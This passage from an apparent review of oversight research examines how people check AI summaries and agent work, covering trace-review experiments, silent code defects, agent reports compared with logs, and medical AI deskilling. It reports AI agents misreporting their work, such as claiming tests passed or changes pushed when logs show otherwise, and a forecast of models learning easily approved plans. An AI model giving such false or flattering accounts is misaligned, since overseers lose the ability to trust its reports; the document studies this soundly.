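Suppose the program mentions the frost in only 3 of the 12 summaries. If Paul assumes that the other nine failures happened in milder weather, he will conclude that a quarter of the failures happened in frost, exactly what he would expect if cold made no difference. He misses a strong pattern, even though none of the summaries is false or gives him a reason to open the original report.

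Faster reading does not necessarily make up for this. If Paul reads at the speeds that Si and colleagues measured, he can get through nearly all 60 summaries in an hour, or about 24 of the original reports. The 24 reports would include about five of the failures. To see more mentions of frost than that, he needs the summaries to keep the detail at a rate r that satisfies

r > 1.01 / 2.53 ≈ 0.40

Even this overstates the value of the summaries. If they keep half of the mentions of frost, Paul sees six failures with frost and six apparently without it. If he read the reports himself, he would see only five failures, but all five would be on freezing nights, so the pattern would be clearer.

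A program that reads all 60 reports together might mention the frost in its summary. It is more likely to omit the frost if it summarises one report at a time, because the weather looks incidental in any single report. Asking the program to keep dates, places and conditions would help, but only if someone knows in advance which details might matter.

### Connecting facts across documents

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 appear to ask people to find such a connection across documents. Li, Bonepalli and Mohanty (2026), in *What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?*, used a suitable task, working out fictional terrorist plots from scattered clues. They explored two ways of using GPT-4, one handling the whole problem at once and the other going step by step. The study is a preliminary look at how the model could assist, so it does not settle whether people notice more or less when they read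 a model's summaries instead of the documents.

*Connecting the Dots* (Hwang, Kambhamettu and Chang, 2026) tested readers, but within a single document. The researchers' tool used AI to link related details in the text, figures and tables of a research paper. People who read the paper with the links scored significantly higher on a quiz than those who read it without them, and the researchers found no evidence that the links made reading slower or more demanding. Like the trails in the ship task, the links left all of the evidence in place and made it easier to compare. The same approach might help across documents, for instance by linking every mention of weather in the pump reports.

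Summaries may be less suitable for strong readers. According to *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), Etkin and colleagues found that people with strong comprehension skills understood a text less accurately from an AI-generated summary than from the original. They suggest that the summaries left out details such readers would have used. Professional reviewers are more likely than the average online participant to resemble this group. But the result is about understanding a text, and a person can understand every report without noticing what the reports have in common.

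The pump reports would be good material for an experiment on this. One group would read the originals, a second would read separate summaries of each report, and a third would read the summaries with links to the originals. Each group would have an hour to read and would then say what the failures have in common. The experimenter could vary how often the summaries mention the frost and see whether the third group opens the originals before it suspects anything.

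### Telling readers that material was filtered

A simple precaution is to tell people that a machine has selected what they are reading. Zhong and Deng (2026), in *When Personalization Backfires*, tested such a label in an online experiment in which 200 people saw identical reviews. The researchers described the reviews to some people as an aggregate summary and to others as content filtered to match their preferences. The second group was significantly less confident in its decisions. A statistical analysis suggested that this was because the label made people more sceptical about the completeness of the information and the system's purpose. This explanation is less certain than the effect of the label, because the researchers varied the label and not the scepticism.

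Zhong and Deng describe the loss of confidence as a psychological cost, but it could help a reviewer, because a person who doubts that the evidence is complete may look for the rest. The experiment measured confidence, not whether people noticed an omission or searched for missing reviews. Like the banner that warned of more violations this month, a general warning might make readers warier of everything without helping them separate good evidence from bad. A drop in confidence would be useful if it occurred mainly when something important was missing, but the experiment could not test this because it used identical reviews.

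The wording of the label probably matters too. "Filtered to match your preferences" suggests a shop or platform with its own motives, and reviewers may react differently to a filter their employer installed to save time. This wording also doesn't show what is missing. If the label on the pump summaries read "weather and dates omitted", Paul would at least know which details to look for in the original reports.

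## Reviewing the work of AI agents

When an AI agent finishes a task, its reviewer usually receives an answer and a trace, a record of the agent's steps that often includes its stated reasons and screenshots. Like a summary with links, a trace lets the reviewer check some of the evidence behind a claim. But the agent chose which pages to open, so the trace contains nothing from the pages it didn't open. The experiments below test whether people find a single error within one task, so they measure detection of a target rather than a pattern.

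### Errors missed in a full trace

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent operates a web browser for its user. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew something about agents.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in a shopping cart, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and read the full trace. Of the 31 completed attempts, 16 gave a wrong result: 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations.

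In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three items as added to the cart when only two were there, and the participant believed it. Reading the text more carefully would have helped with the aquarium task but not with the pizza order, where the text was false and only the browser showed what was in the cart.

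Participants could step in while the agent worked, so these failures were the joint result of the person and the agent and don't isolate how well people detect errors. Participants complained that the text and screenshots were long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway. More participants preferred the screenshots than preferred the text, but none of the three studies tested which helps people find more errors.

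### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, used these summaries to judge whether the agent's answers to finished tasks were right. The participants could also open relevant screenshots and the full trace.

The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as a sequence of boxes. The Citation design was a short text that justified the answer, with links from its claims to screenshots. The Specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, each with a checkbox that was ticked if the agent had met it. It also listed the agent's assumptions, for instance that a family buying a museum membership would bring no guests.

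| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 6.5 min | 6.5 min | 8.7 min |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows what the agent planned more clearly than what it did. In the first study, the agent often missed tuna recipes because it did not scroll down to them. A box labelled "search the appetiser section" would look the same whether or not the agent had scrolled.

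Participants took longer with the Specification and opened the full trace more often (eight times, compared with four for the Flowchart and two for the Citation design), so some of its advantage may come from extra checking. Some participants found the design confusing because it separated the agent's findings from the order in which the agent made them.

However, the ranking of the three designs is uncertain. Each design had its own tasks, and only two of each design's tasks had wrong answers. The percentages for those wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. If one design happened to get a task with an obvious error, that task alone could bring its rate to about 50%.

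### Faster checking and higher confidence

The third study tested an interface that combined the Specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original trace and four with the new interface, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could search the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per task.

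Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reported the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (M_new − M_old) / s

Here M_new and M_old are the averages with each interface, s is the standard deviation, and J is a correction slightly below 1 for small samples. When participants caught a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the original trace. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so

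g = 0.97 × (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 ≈ −0.65

If the times follow a normal distribution, the average time with the new interface was shorter than about 74% of the times with the original trace.

| | Original trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
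| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The value of 0.18 comes from a version of the formula for paired measurements and represents two more correct judgments out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants caught the same number of wrong answers with each interface, 13 of 24. The two additional correct judgments were on right answers that participants accepted with the new interface.

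The 0.85 means that people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new interface, by a little over one point on the seven-point scale. The green ticks may partly explain this. The researchers based them on the agent's account of its work, so if the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a tick beside that requirement. This made the agent's false claim look independently confirmed.

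Samples of 12 can reveal problems that designers had not thought of, but they measure effects poorly. If 12 people each try two interfaces, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true effect is at least about 0.9 standard deviations. The interval for accuracy includes both a large improvement and a moderate decline, so the study doesn't show that the interface leaves accuracy unchanged. The interval for the difference in time includes zero.

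The interval for confidence excludes zero, but only just, and it is the only one of the nine intervals in the results that does. If the interface had no effect on anything and the nine intervals were independent, the chance that at least one would exclude zero is

1 − 0.95^9 ≈ 0.37

The intervals for time and confidence are probably also too narrow, because they treat judgments by the same person as independent. The rise in false confidence is a plausible warning that a larger experiment would need to confirm.

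Free access to the web could also have hidden a difference between the interfaces. Many participants gathered their own evidence by doing the task themselves, and they still accepted 22 of the 48 wrong answers across the two conditions. They often checked arithmetic, or whether a screenshot matched the text beside it, and missed an error elsewhere. One participant reported being able to check individual facts but not whether the agent's search was complete, which is the same difficulty Paul has with the logs that his filter withholds.

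### Code that passes its checks

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) studied what people do when nothing in an agent's output signals an error. Thirty-six people each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks, such as adding up members' bills or merging overlapping class times. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In two others, the code had a silent defect, which violated a requirement but passed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, the checks failed and a comment explained the problem.

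Participants' code had to pass checks before they could submit it, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. The material they had to judge was all symbolic, and they could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

Participants readily identified the visible failures, as expected, since they could not finish a task without a pass. They fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). The article does not report how often they wrongly changed correct code, so we cannot calculate d′ from these results.

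The rate varied between tasks, from 1 of 12 for overlapping class times to 9 of 12 for bills. This range is much wider than the gap between the Flowchart and the Specification, which makes it more likely that the ranking of those designs reflects their tasks. The variation also means the 39% rate applies to these six defects, not to silent defects in general.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. After about four in five of the failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 for defects they had fixed and 4.12 for those they had not. An employer who asked reviewers to flag work they were unsure about would have received few warnings about these defects.

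Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, at least when comparing ratings from the same person. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed another, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the one they fixed. However, they gave these ratings after each task, so finding a defect could have made their checking seem more thorough in hindsight.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but experience with AI agents had no measurable relation to success. The tasks were small enough for a participant to read all of the code, which may not be possible in a large project. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also delegated relatively small tasks, so neither study covers the review of long and complex work.

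### Missing evidence and misread evidence

All participants in the coding experiment were free to gather evidence, and in 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the required checks. Dissanayake and colleagues asked whether what the participants did could have exposed the defect.

In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Asking the agent to check its work, or rerunning the supplied example, would not necessarily reveal this. Nor would a test with a cancelled charge. But a test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Someone could also find the defect by reading the code. The 71 cases ended as follows:

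| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks | 23 |
| Tested for a different problem | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, then, the participant never had evidence that would have exposed the defect. The participant had the evidence and misread it in only five. The exact numbers depend on how the researchers classified people's actions. Two of them independently coded a sample of the data and agreed on 75% of it, so some cases might belong in a neighbouring row.

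We can estimate how much each problem lowered the success rate. Participants produced revealing evidence in 35 cases and went on to fix 26 of those defects, or 74%. They fixed two other defects without a targeted test. If everyone had obtained revealing evidence and used it equally well, the success rate would have been about 74% instead of 39%. If nobody had misread the evidence but just as many people had failed to obtain it, the rate would have been about 45%. The first estimate is probably too high, because people who didn't think of the right test may also be worse at interpreting its result.

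In the life-support simulation described earlier, participants misread evidence more often than they missed it. This could be because they had learned to consult a fixed set of readings to confirm each diagnosis, while the programmers had to invent a test.

Ines is in the same position as the programmers. Even with all 1,000 logs, she won't find a habit if she never makes the comparison that would reveal it. An automated aid could suggest comparisons or, as Dissanayake and colleagues propose, point out requirements that nobody has tested. Some participants asked the coding agent itself to write the tests. That can help, but if the agent has misunderstood a requirement, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding.

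### How long a warning lasts

After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions were correct. They fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, compared with 28% in the first. They made extra checks about as often as before (91% of cases, compared with 92%), but their checks produced revealing evidence more often (57%, compared with 42%), and they were more likely to recognise the defect. Feedback may have taught them to check better, but practice could have done the same, and the study had no group without feedback to rule this out.

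A visible failure seemed to make people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. But these 11 cases came from six people, and some of the tasks were much harder than others. Over the whole experiment, participants fixed about 39% of silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. In the life-support simulation, an early failure of the aid had a more lasting effect. These experiments do not yet show how often an employer would need to plant errors to keep reviewers alert.

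### Supervising an agent while it works

Reviewers can also watch an agent and stop it before it makes a mistake. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared people who supervised an agent with people who did the same tasks by hand. The websites used dark patterns, which are designs that trick or pressure users into choices they might not otherwise make. One example is a pre-ticked box that allows data sharing.

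Twenty-two people each did eight tasks by hand and supervised eight others, with a different dark pattern in each task. For the supervised tasks, they watched recordings of Operator, a web agent from OpenAI. They could pause the recording, let it play to show they approved of the agent's actions, or skip it to object.

Across the 16 dark patterns, people avoided an average of 72% when they worked by hand and 85% when they supervised an agent. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped on 14 of the tasks, but their table shows higher avoidance on ten, no change on four and lower avoidance on two. Each figure in the table comes from only about 11 people.

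Better detection does not seem to explain the improvement. Participants said they had noticed no dark pattern on 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did by hand. The agent itself was responsible for some of the gain. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. The published rates give these averages for the two groups of tasks:

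| | By hand | Supervising |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 dark patterns that Operator avoided alone | 90% | 98% |
| The 5 on which it stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

Even on the five where the agent asked for help, a higher avoidance rate doesn't show that people noticed the dark pattern. Stopping the agent counted as avoidance whatever the reason, and people often stopped it because it did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. They may have just become more willing to object. Every website in the experiment contained a dark pattern, so there were no honest pages on which to measure false alarms.

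Supervisors also saw less of each page. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected and overlooked manipulative claims about the others. One explained, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." The other products were still visible, but the agent's choice drew attention away from them. Supervisors also had to switch between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and many had to guess why it had chosen something. These problems might be different with a live agent, which a supervisor could question or take over from.

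*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four oversight strategies with 48 participants on live websites. The strategies differed in how people delegated the work and how closely they stayed involved. Strategy more reliably affected how often people encountered problematic actions than whether they corrected those actions once they were visible. The agent took fewer problematic actions under a plan-based strategy, but people did not become correspondingly better at stepping in. No strategy was best on every measure of participants' experience.

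Participants' comments suggested that people needed both the right controls and the ability to recognise when their judgment was needed, which a silent defect prevents. The results also show why researchers need to measure detection separately from outcomes. A good plan or a cautious agent can reduce harm without making the supervisor better at noticing errors, and a study that counted only bad outcomes might credit the supervisor for the improvement.

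### Errors that repeat across runs

None of these experiments had people compare many runs of an agent and say what its errors have in common. But their materials contain patterns that a reviewer looking at each run on its own would miss.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues noticed a pattern in Magentic-UI's assumptions. The agent consistently assumed that the user lived in Washington State when checking a children's museum that listed all its prices on one page. It consistently assumed that the user lived elsewhere when checking an aquarium where residents had to tick a box to claim their price. Either assumption could seem reasonable in a single run. Together, they suggest that the agent makes whichever assumption takes the least effort, which could also affect tasks unrelated to ticket prices.

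Two of the silent defects in the coding experiment also share a cause. The agent's code followed the order of the list and ignored the recorded times. In one task, it kept the first status reading it found for each machine instead of the latest. In another, it kept the first waiting-list request it found for each member instead of the earliest. A reviewer who compared the two defects could predict that the agent would mishandle other records that arrive out of order. The researchers scored whether participants fixed each defect, but not whether participants noticed the shared cause.

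An experiment on patterns could use the same kind of material, with reviewers seeing 40 finished runs, either as full traces or as short lists of the agent's assumptions, and then predicting what the agent would assume in new tasks. The lists would make runs much easier to compare, but only if they included the relevant assumption. A third group could choose tasks for the agent, and each member could have a partner who sees the same runs but doesn't choose the tasks. Comparing members with their partners would test whether people learn more about an agent's habits by choosing the evidence. The list group's results would show how much of that advantage a good summary can replace.

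## Evidence from systems in everyday use

Records of ordinary work cover real tasks over months, whereas experiments use designed tasks and last hours. However, these records rarely show what a reviewer would have noticed without the machine. Software development and medicine keep unusually detailed records. Coding agents log every step, and later diagnoses can show what a medical reviewer missed. The medical studies below measure the detection of single targets, while the studies of coding agents mostly describe what reviewers receive and how they say they check it.

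### What an agent's report leaves out

When a coding agent finishes a job, it usually writes a closing message about what it did, and the developer may read little else. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the agents' logs in 5,851 sessions that developers recorded in their own projects. The logs contained 355,942 tool calls, each a single operation such as reading a file, editing it or running a command.

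The comparison used two measures. Omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. Recoverability is how well a reader could rebuild the log from the report alone. Suppose an agent reads four files, edits three and runs three commands, then reports, "I fixed the date bug and ran the tests." The two claims match one edit and one command, so

omission = 1 − 2/10 = 0.8

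To measure recoverability, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a language model the report without the log and asked it to list the kinds of action the report implied. Here the list would contain one edit and one command. They scored each list with F1, which combines precision (the share of the list that is right) with recall (the share of the log that the list covers):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.2 / 1.2 ≈ 0.33

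Across the real sessions, omission averaged 0.906, so a report referred to about one action in eleven. Recoverability averaged 0.20, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe as about a fifth of what the agent did. That description is generous. If everything on the model's list was right, an F1 of 0.20 means the list covered only about 11% of the actions. The list also gave only the kind of each action, not the file or command involved.

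Much of the omission results from the study's counting method. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report had four claims, each of which could match only one action, so even a well-written report of that length could be credited with mentioning at most 7% of the actions. The claim "I updated all twelve handlers" would count as a reference to a single edit. The study also compared only the last message of a session with the log of the whole session. Sessions averaged about seven agent responses, so an earlier message may have described some of the work that the last one left out.

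Leaving out most actions can also be appropriate. A developer who wants a bug fixed doesn't need to hear about the thirty files the agent opened to find it, and a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. An omission matters when the reader would have wanted to know about the action. About 0.3% of the logged actions were commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. A reviewer would learn more from how often reports mention those commands than from an average over all actions.

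For someone looking for a pattern, however, the unremarkable actions may be the evidence. Paul cannot learn from closing reports how often the agent skips a test unless the agent records what it did not do, and only about 5% of the claims did this. A report that leaves a lot out would not alert him to trouble either, because omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

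### Checking claims against the log

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to find out how many of the claims were unsupported. Simple rules could match a claim that named a file or a command. A language model judged the claims that the rules could not place, which were just over half of the total. To test the model, the researchers took 99 of its verdicts and checked by hand whether any action in the log supported the claim:

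| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Person: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Person: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model and the person agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 56%. Given how often each of them answered "supported", they would have agreed on about 45% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455) ≈ 0.19

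The model failed this test, and its errors more often favoured the agent. It accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the person found unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusion from its estimate that 35% of all claims lacked support. They still use its matches to calculate omission, arguing that a lenient judge can only make reports look more complete than they are. That is a fair point about leniency, but the limit of one action per claim raises the omission figure.

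Paul's employer might like to automate the job the model was doing, which was to compare reports with logs. A program that did this as badly as the model did would pass most of the unsupported claims. A stronger model might do better, although the question may be hard for people too. In an earlier round of checking that allowed the answer "partial", 77% of the hand judgments were "partial".

Some of the claims were clearly unsupported. One agent reported that all tests had passed when its commands had only searched the test files. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, but its log contained no push command. The 99 claims were not a simple random sample, so they do not show how common unsupported claims are. If Paul's agent wrote such reports, jobs with skipped tests would look like jobs with passing tests, and reading more reports would only strengthen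 the false impression.

### Reports that resemble the plan

Many agents write a plan before they start. In the 2,646 sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could compare a plan with a log, agents abandoned an average of 28% of the planned steps. The researchers then examined whether the closing report was closer to the plan or to the work.

Suppose an agent plans to edit a file and run the tests. It edits the file but doesn't run the tests, then reports having done both. All of the report matches the plan and half of it matches the log, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to the log, and a negative score means the opposite.

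The median score was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the score rose as the work departed further from the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55, and this relation still held after adjusting for the lengths of all three records. The measure is crude because it sorts everything an agent does into six kinds of action. Running the tests and listing a folder's contents can both count as running a command. Departing from a plan is also not a sign of bad work, since developers were no more likely to correct the code afterwards when the agent had strayed further.

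This study did not include human readers. The model that tried to rebuild the logs was instructed not to add steps that a competent agent would probably have taken, but a developer who knows the project would make such guesses and might often be right. The results describe the evidence that reviewers receive, but the study did not test what people notice in it.

### How developers check agents

If an agent's report matches its plan more closely than its work did, the report is most likely to mislead people who rely on the plan, as some developers do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers who frequently used coding agents, several of whom judged the agent's work by its plan. One said, "I just look at the plan," and added that they did not care what the agent did in between. If an agent skips a step but reports as though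 it had followed the plan, the report will match the plan, but neither is evidence of what the agent did.

The developers also used other shortcuts. Many took passing tests as proof that the code was right, although the silent defects in the coding experiment described earlier all passed their checks. They skimmed summaries and the files an agent had changed, looking for anything odd, and rarely watched an agent while it worked. When a task involved an unfamiliar programming language or library, some simply trusted the agent. One developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed, but agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if different models tend to make the same mistakes.

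Not everyone worked this way. One developer read and approved every line of code that other people's systems would depend on. Others checked prototypes lightly because little would be lost if they failed, as the threshold rule for opening sources recommends. But skimming does not replace a random sample, because the developer chooses where to look.

The interviews also contain a rare example of pattern detection in everyday oversight. Several developers had come to treat unusually long runs or conversations as a sign that an agent was going astray, and one put the danger point between half an hour and an hour. No single session could have taught them this, and they seem to have learned it by working with agents day after day rather than by reading records that a program had selected. But nobody checked the belief against logs, and there was no comparison group of people who knew the agents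 only from summaries.

Developers also found it harder to review code they had not written. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. This shows unfamiliarity with one program rather than a decline in general skill. Interviews can reveal such practices and difficulties, but they cannot show how common they are or how many faults developers miss. Twelve of the 17 people interviewed worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did, and practices there may differ from those elsewhere.

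### The claim that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw a stronger conclusion in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the longer people use and supervise AI agents, the more they lose the attention, judgment and skill that supervision requires.

Mitchell and colleagues cite several kinds of evidence for this, including Endsley and Kiris's experiment with an expert system. An essay-writing study found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who used a language model. The colonoscopy study discussed below found that after doctors began using AI routinely, they detected fewer growths when working without it than they had before. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on the developer interview study, which Passi helped to write, so the two works are not independent.

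Most of this evidence is about people who use AI or automation, not people who supervise agents. The interviews cover developers who do supervise agents, but nobody measured their skill at two points in time. No study has yet followed the overseers of AI agents and found that they became worse at oversight, so the general claim is an extrapolation from similar cases. The extrapolation is reasonable because some of those cases closely resemble a reviewer's work.

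Mitchell and colleagues also forecast a feedback loop. Companies train models partly on people's approval, and a tired reviewer approves a fluent plan quickly. If the company treats that approval as a success, the next model will write plans that are even easier to approve. Reviewers will then look less closely, and their approvals will become even less informative. Research supports some of these links. For example, studies have found that people preferred models that flattered them. However, Mitchell and colleagues call the whole loop "potential" and cite no case in which anyone has observed all of it. A company could test for it by planting the same errors in the work of successive models and checking whether reviewers caught fewer of them each time.

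One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to assess, while an agent acts, so its user has to follow a plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The first point shows that the task is harder, but not that people can't learn it, and the second is a prediction.

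Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies that are worth considering even if their forecast is wrong. These include planted errors, enforced breaks, task rotation, regular work without AI, and asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking how carefully people review is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data for other purposes.

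### Breast screening sorted by AI

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) compared this with automated sorting, in which an AI system first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. According to Lund University, where the trial's leader works, the system also marked suspicious findings in the images.

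Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for 105,915 women, whom the trial assigned to one procedure or the other at random. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews them together with the earlier results on detection and workload:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
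|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload was 44.2% lower with AI. Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not find but that were detected before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They matter here because a sorting program could help radiologists find more cancers overall while drawing their attention away from a dangerous type.

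The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20% and succeeded, but they did not establish a decrease. Allegretto nevertheless reported a 12% reduction as a finding in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

The evidence that detection improved is stronger. The hit rate, which doctors call "sensitivity", rose by almost 7 percentage points while the false-alarm rate stayed at 1.5%. The combined d′ of the radiologists and the AI rose from about 2.8 to 3.0, so the gain was not just due to a greater readiness to call women back.

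It is less clear how much the additional detections will help patients. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but was followed by only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Without AI, most of the additional cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed during the follow-up. Some would presumably have been found at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder, and others might never have caused harm. As Sánchez points out, the trial measured neither deaths nor the detection of harmless cancers. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, is more hopeful because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

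The trial's AI sorted the mammograms but withheld none of them, so every woman's images had at least one human reader. If workload simply means the number of readings, we can estimate the share x that received a second one:

1 + x = 2 × (1 − 0.442), so x ≈ 0.12

The equivalent for Paul's company would be to have one reviewer read all 1,000 logs and a second read the 120 that looked most suspicious. Reading only those 120 would leave the other 880 unread. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that, in a separate set of screening records, the version of the AI that MASAI used gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. A filter that forwarded only the top scores would have withheld the other 13%.

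Women were assigned to the two procedures at random, so the groups should have been alike in age, health and everything else that affects the risk of cancer. The difference in detection can therefore be attributed to the AI-supported procedure. Because that procedure combined sorting with marks on the images, the trial does not show how much each contributed. It also covered only one national programme and one AI system. Non-randomised studies elsewhere found similar increases in detection, of 17% and 18%, but the groups of women or readers they compared may have differed in other ways.

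### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

MASAI measured how well radiologists and AI did together, but not how well the radiologists would read without AI afterwards, which is the question Mitchell and colleagues raise. The best-known evidence on that question comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI tool can mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

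Four centres in Poland introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021, and from then on the date of an examination determined whether the tool was on or off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared only examinations done without AI, from roughly three months before the introduction and three months after it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, averaging almost 28 years in the profession.

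This tests return-to-manual performance on real patients, but nobody knows how many of them had adenomas, so a lower rate could mean that the doctors missed more adenomas or that there were fewer to find. The patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex did not weaken the result. The odds of finding an adenoma after the introduction were 0.73 times the odds before it without the adjustment, and 0.69 times with it. The reason for the examination is harder to adjust for, because it was unknown for 35% of patients before the introduction and 40% after.

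A heavier workload might also explain the fall in detection. The study included 795 colonoscopies from the first period and 1,382 from the second, 734 of them with AI. The second figure excludes the first 100 at each centre. The same doctors performed the examinations in both periods. If these figures reflect their real workload, they were doing at least 70% more colonoscopies after the tool was introduced, and haste or fatigue could have lowered detection whether or not they had lost any skill.

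A comparison of this kind attributes to the AI everything else that changed at the same time. To separate the two, a researcher needs similar doctors who did not start using AI:

effect of AI = (after − before) with AI introduced − (after − before) without it

The Polish study measured the change in detection only at centres that used AI, where it fell by 6 points. If detection had also fallen by 4 points that winter at centres without AI, the tool would account for 2 of the 6 points. If it had risen by 2 points at those centres, the tool would account for a fall of 8 points.

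The study also provides little evidence about the most dangerous growths. Doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per examination before and 0.063 after. This is somewhat reassuring, but such growths are rare, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall of nearly half.

In a comment quoted by Scimex, a science news service, Omer Ahmad of University College London called the result the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Sánchez classes it as an early signal that is open to confounding. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors are reallocating their skills. When a tool reliably spots growths, a doctor may practise spotting them less and give more attention to viewing every part of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. This could be beneficial while the tool is on, but the Polish study did not measure whether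 the doctors improved at anything else.

In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov suggest that doctors wait for the machine's marks instead of searching systematically, and cite an eye-tracking study in which people moved their eyes less with AI. This change of habit seems at least as likely as a loss of perceptual skill, since three months is a short time to lose an ability built over almost 28 years. Habits might also be easier to restore. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry more about trainees, who may never develop the search pattern. The study included no trainees, so it provides no evidence for or against that concern.

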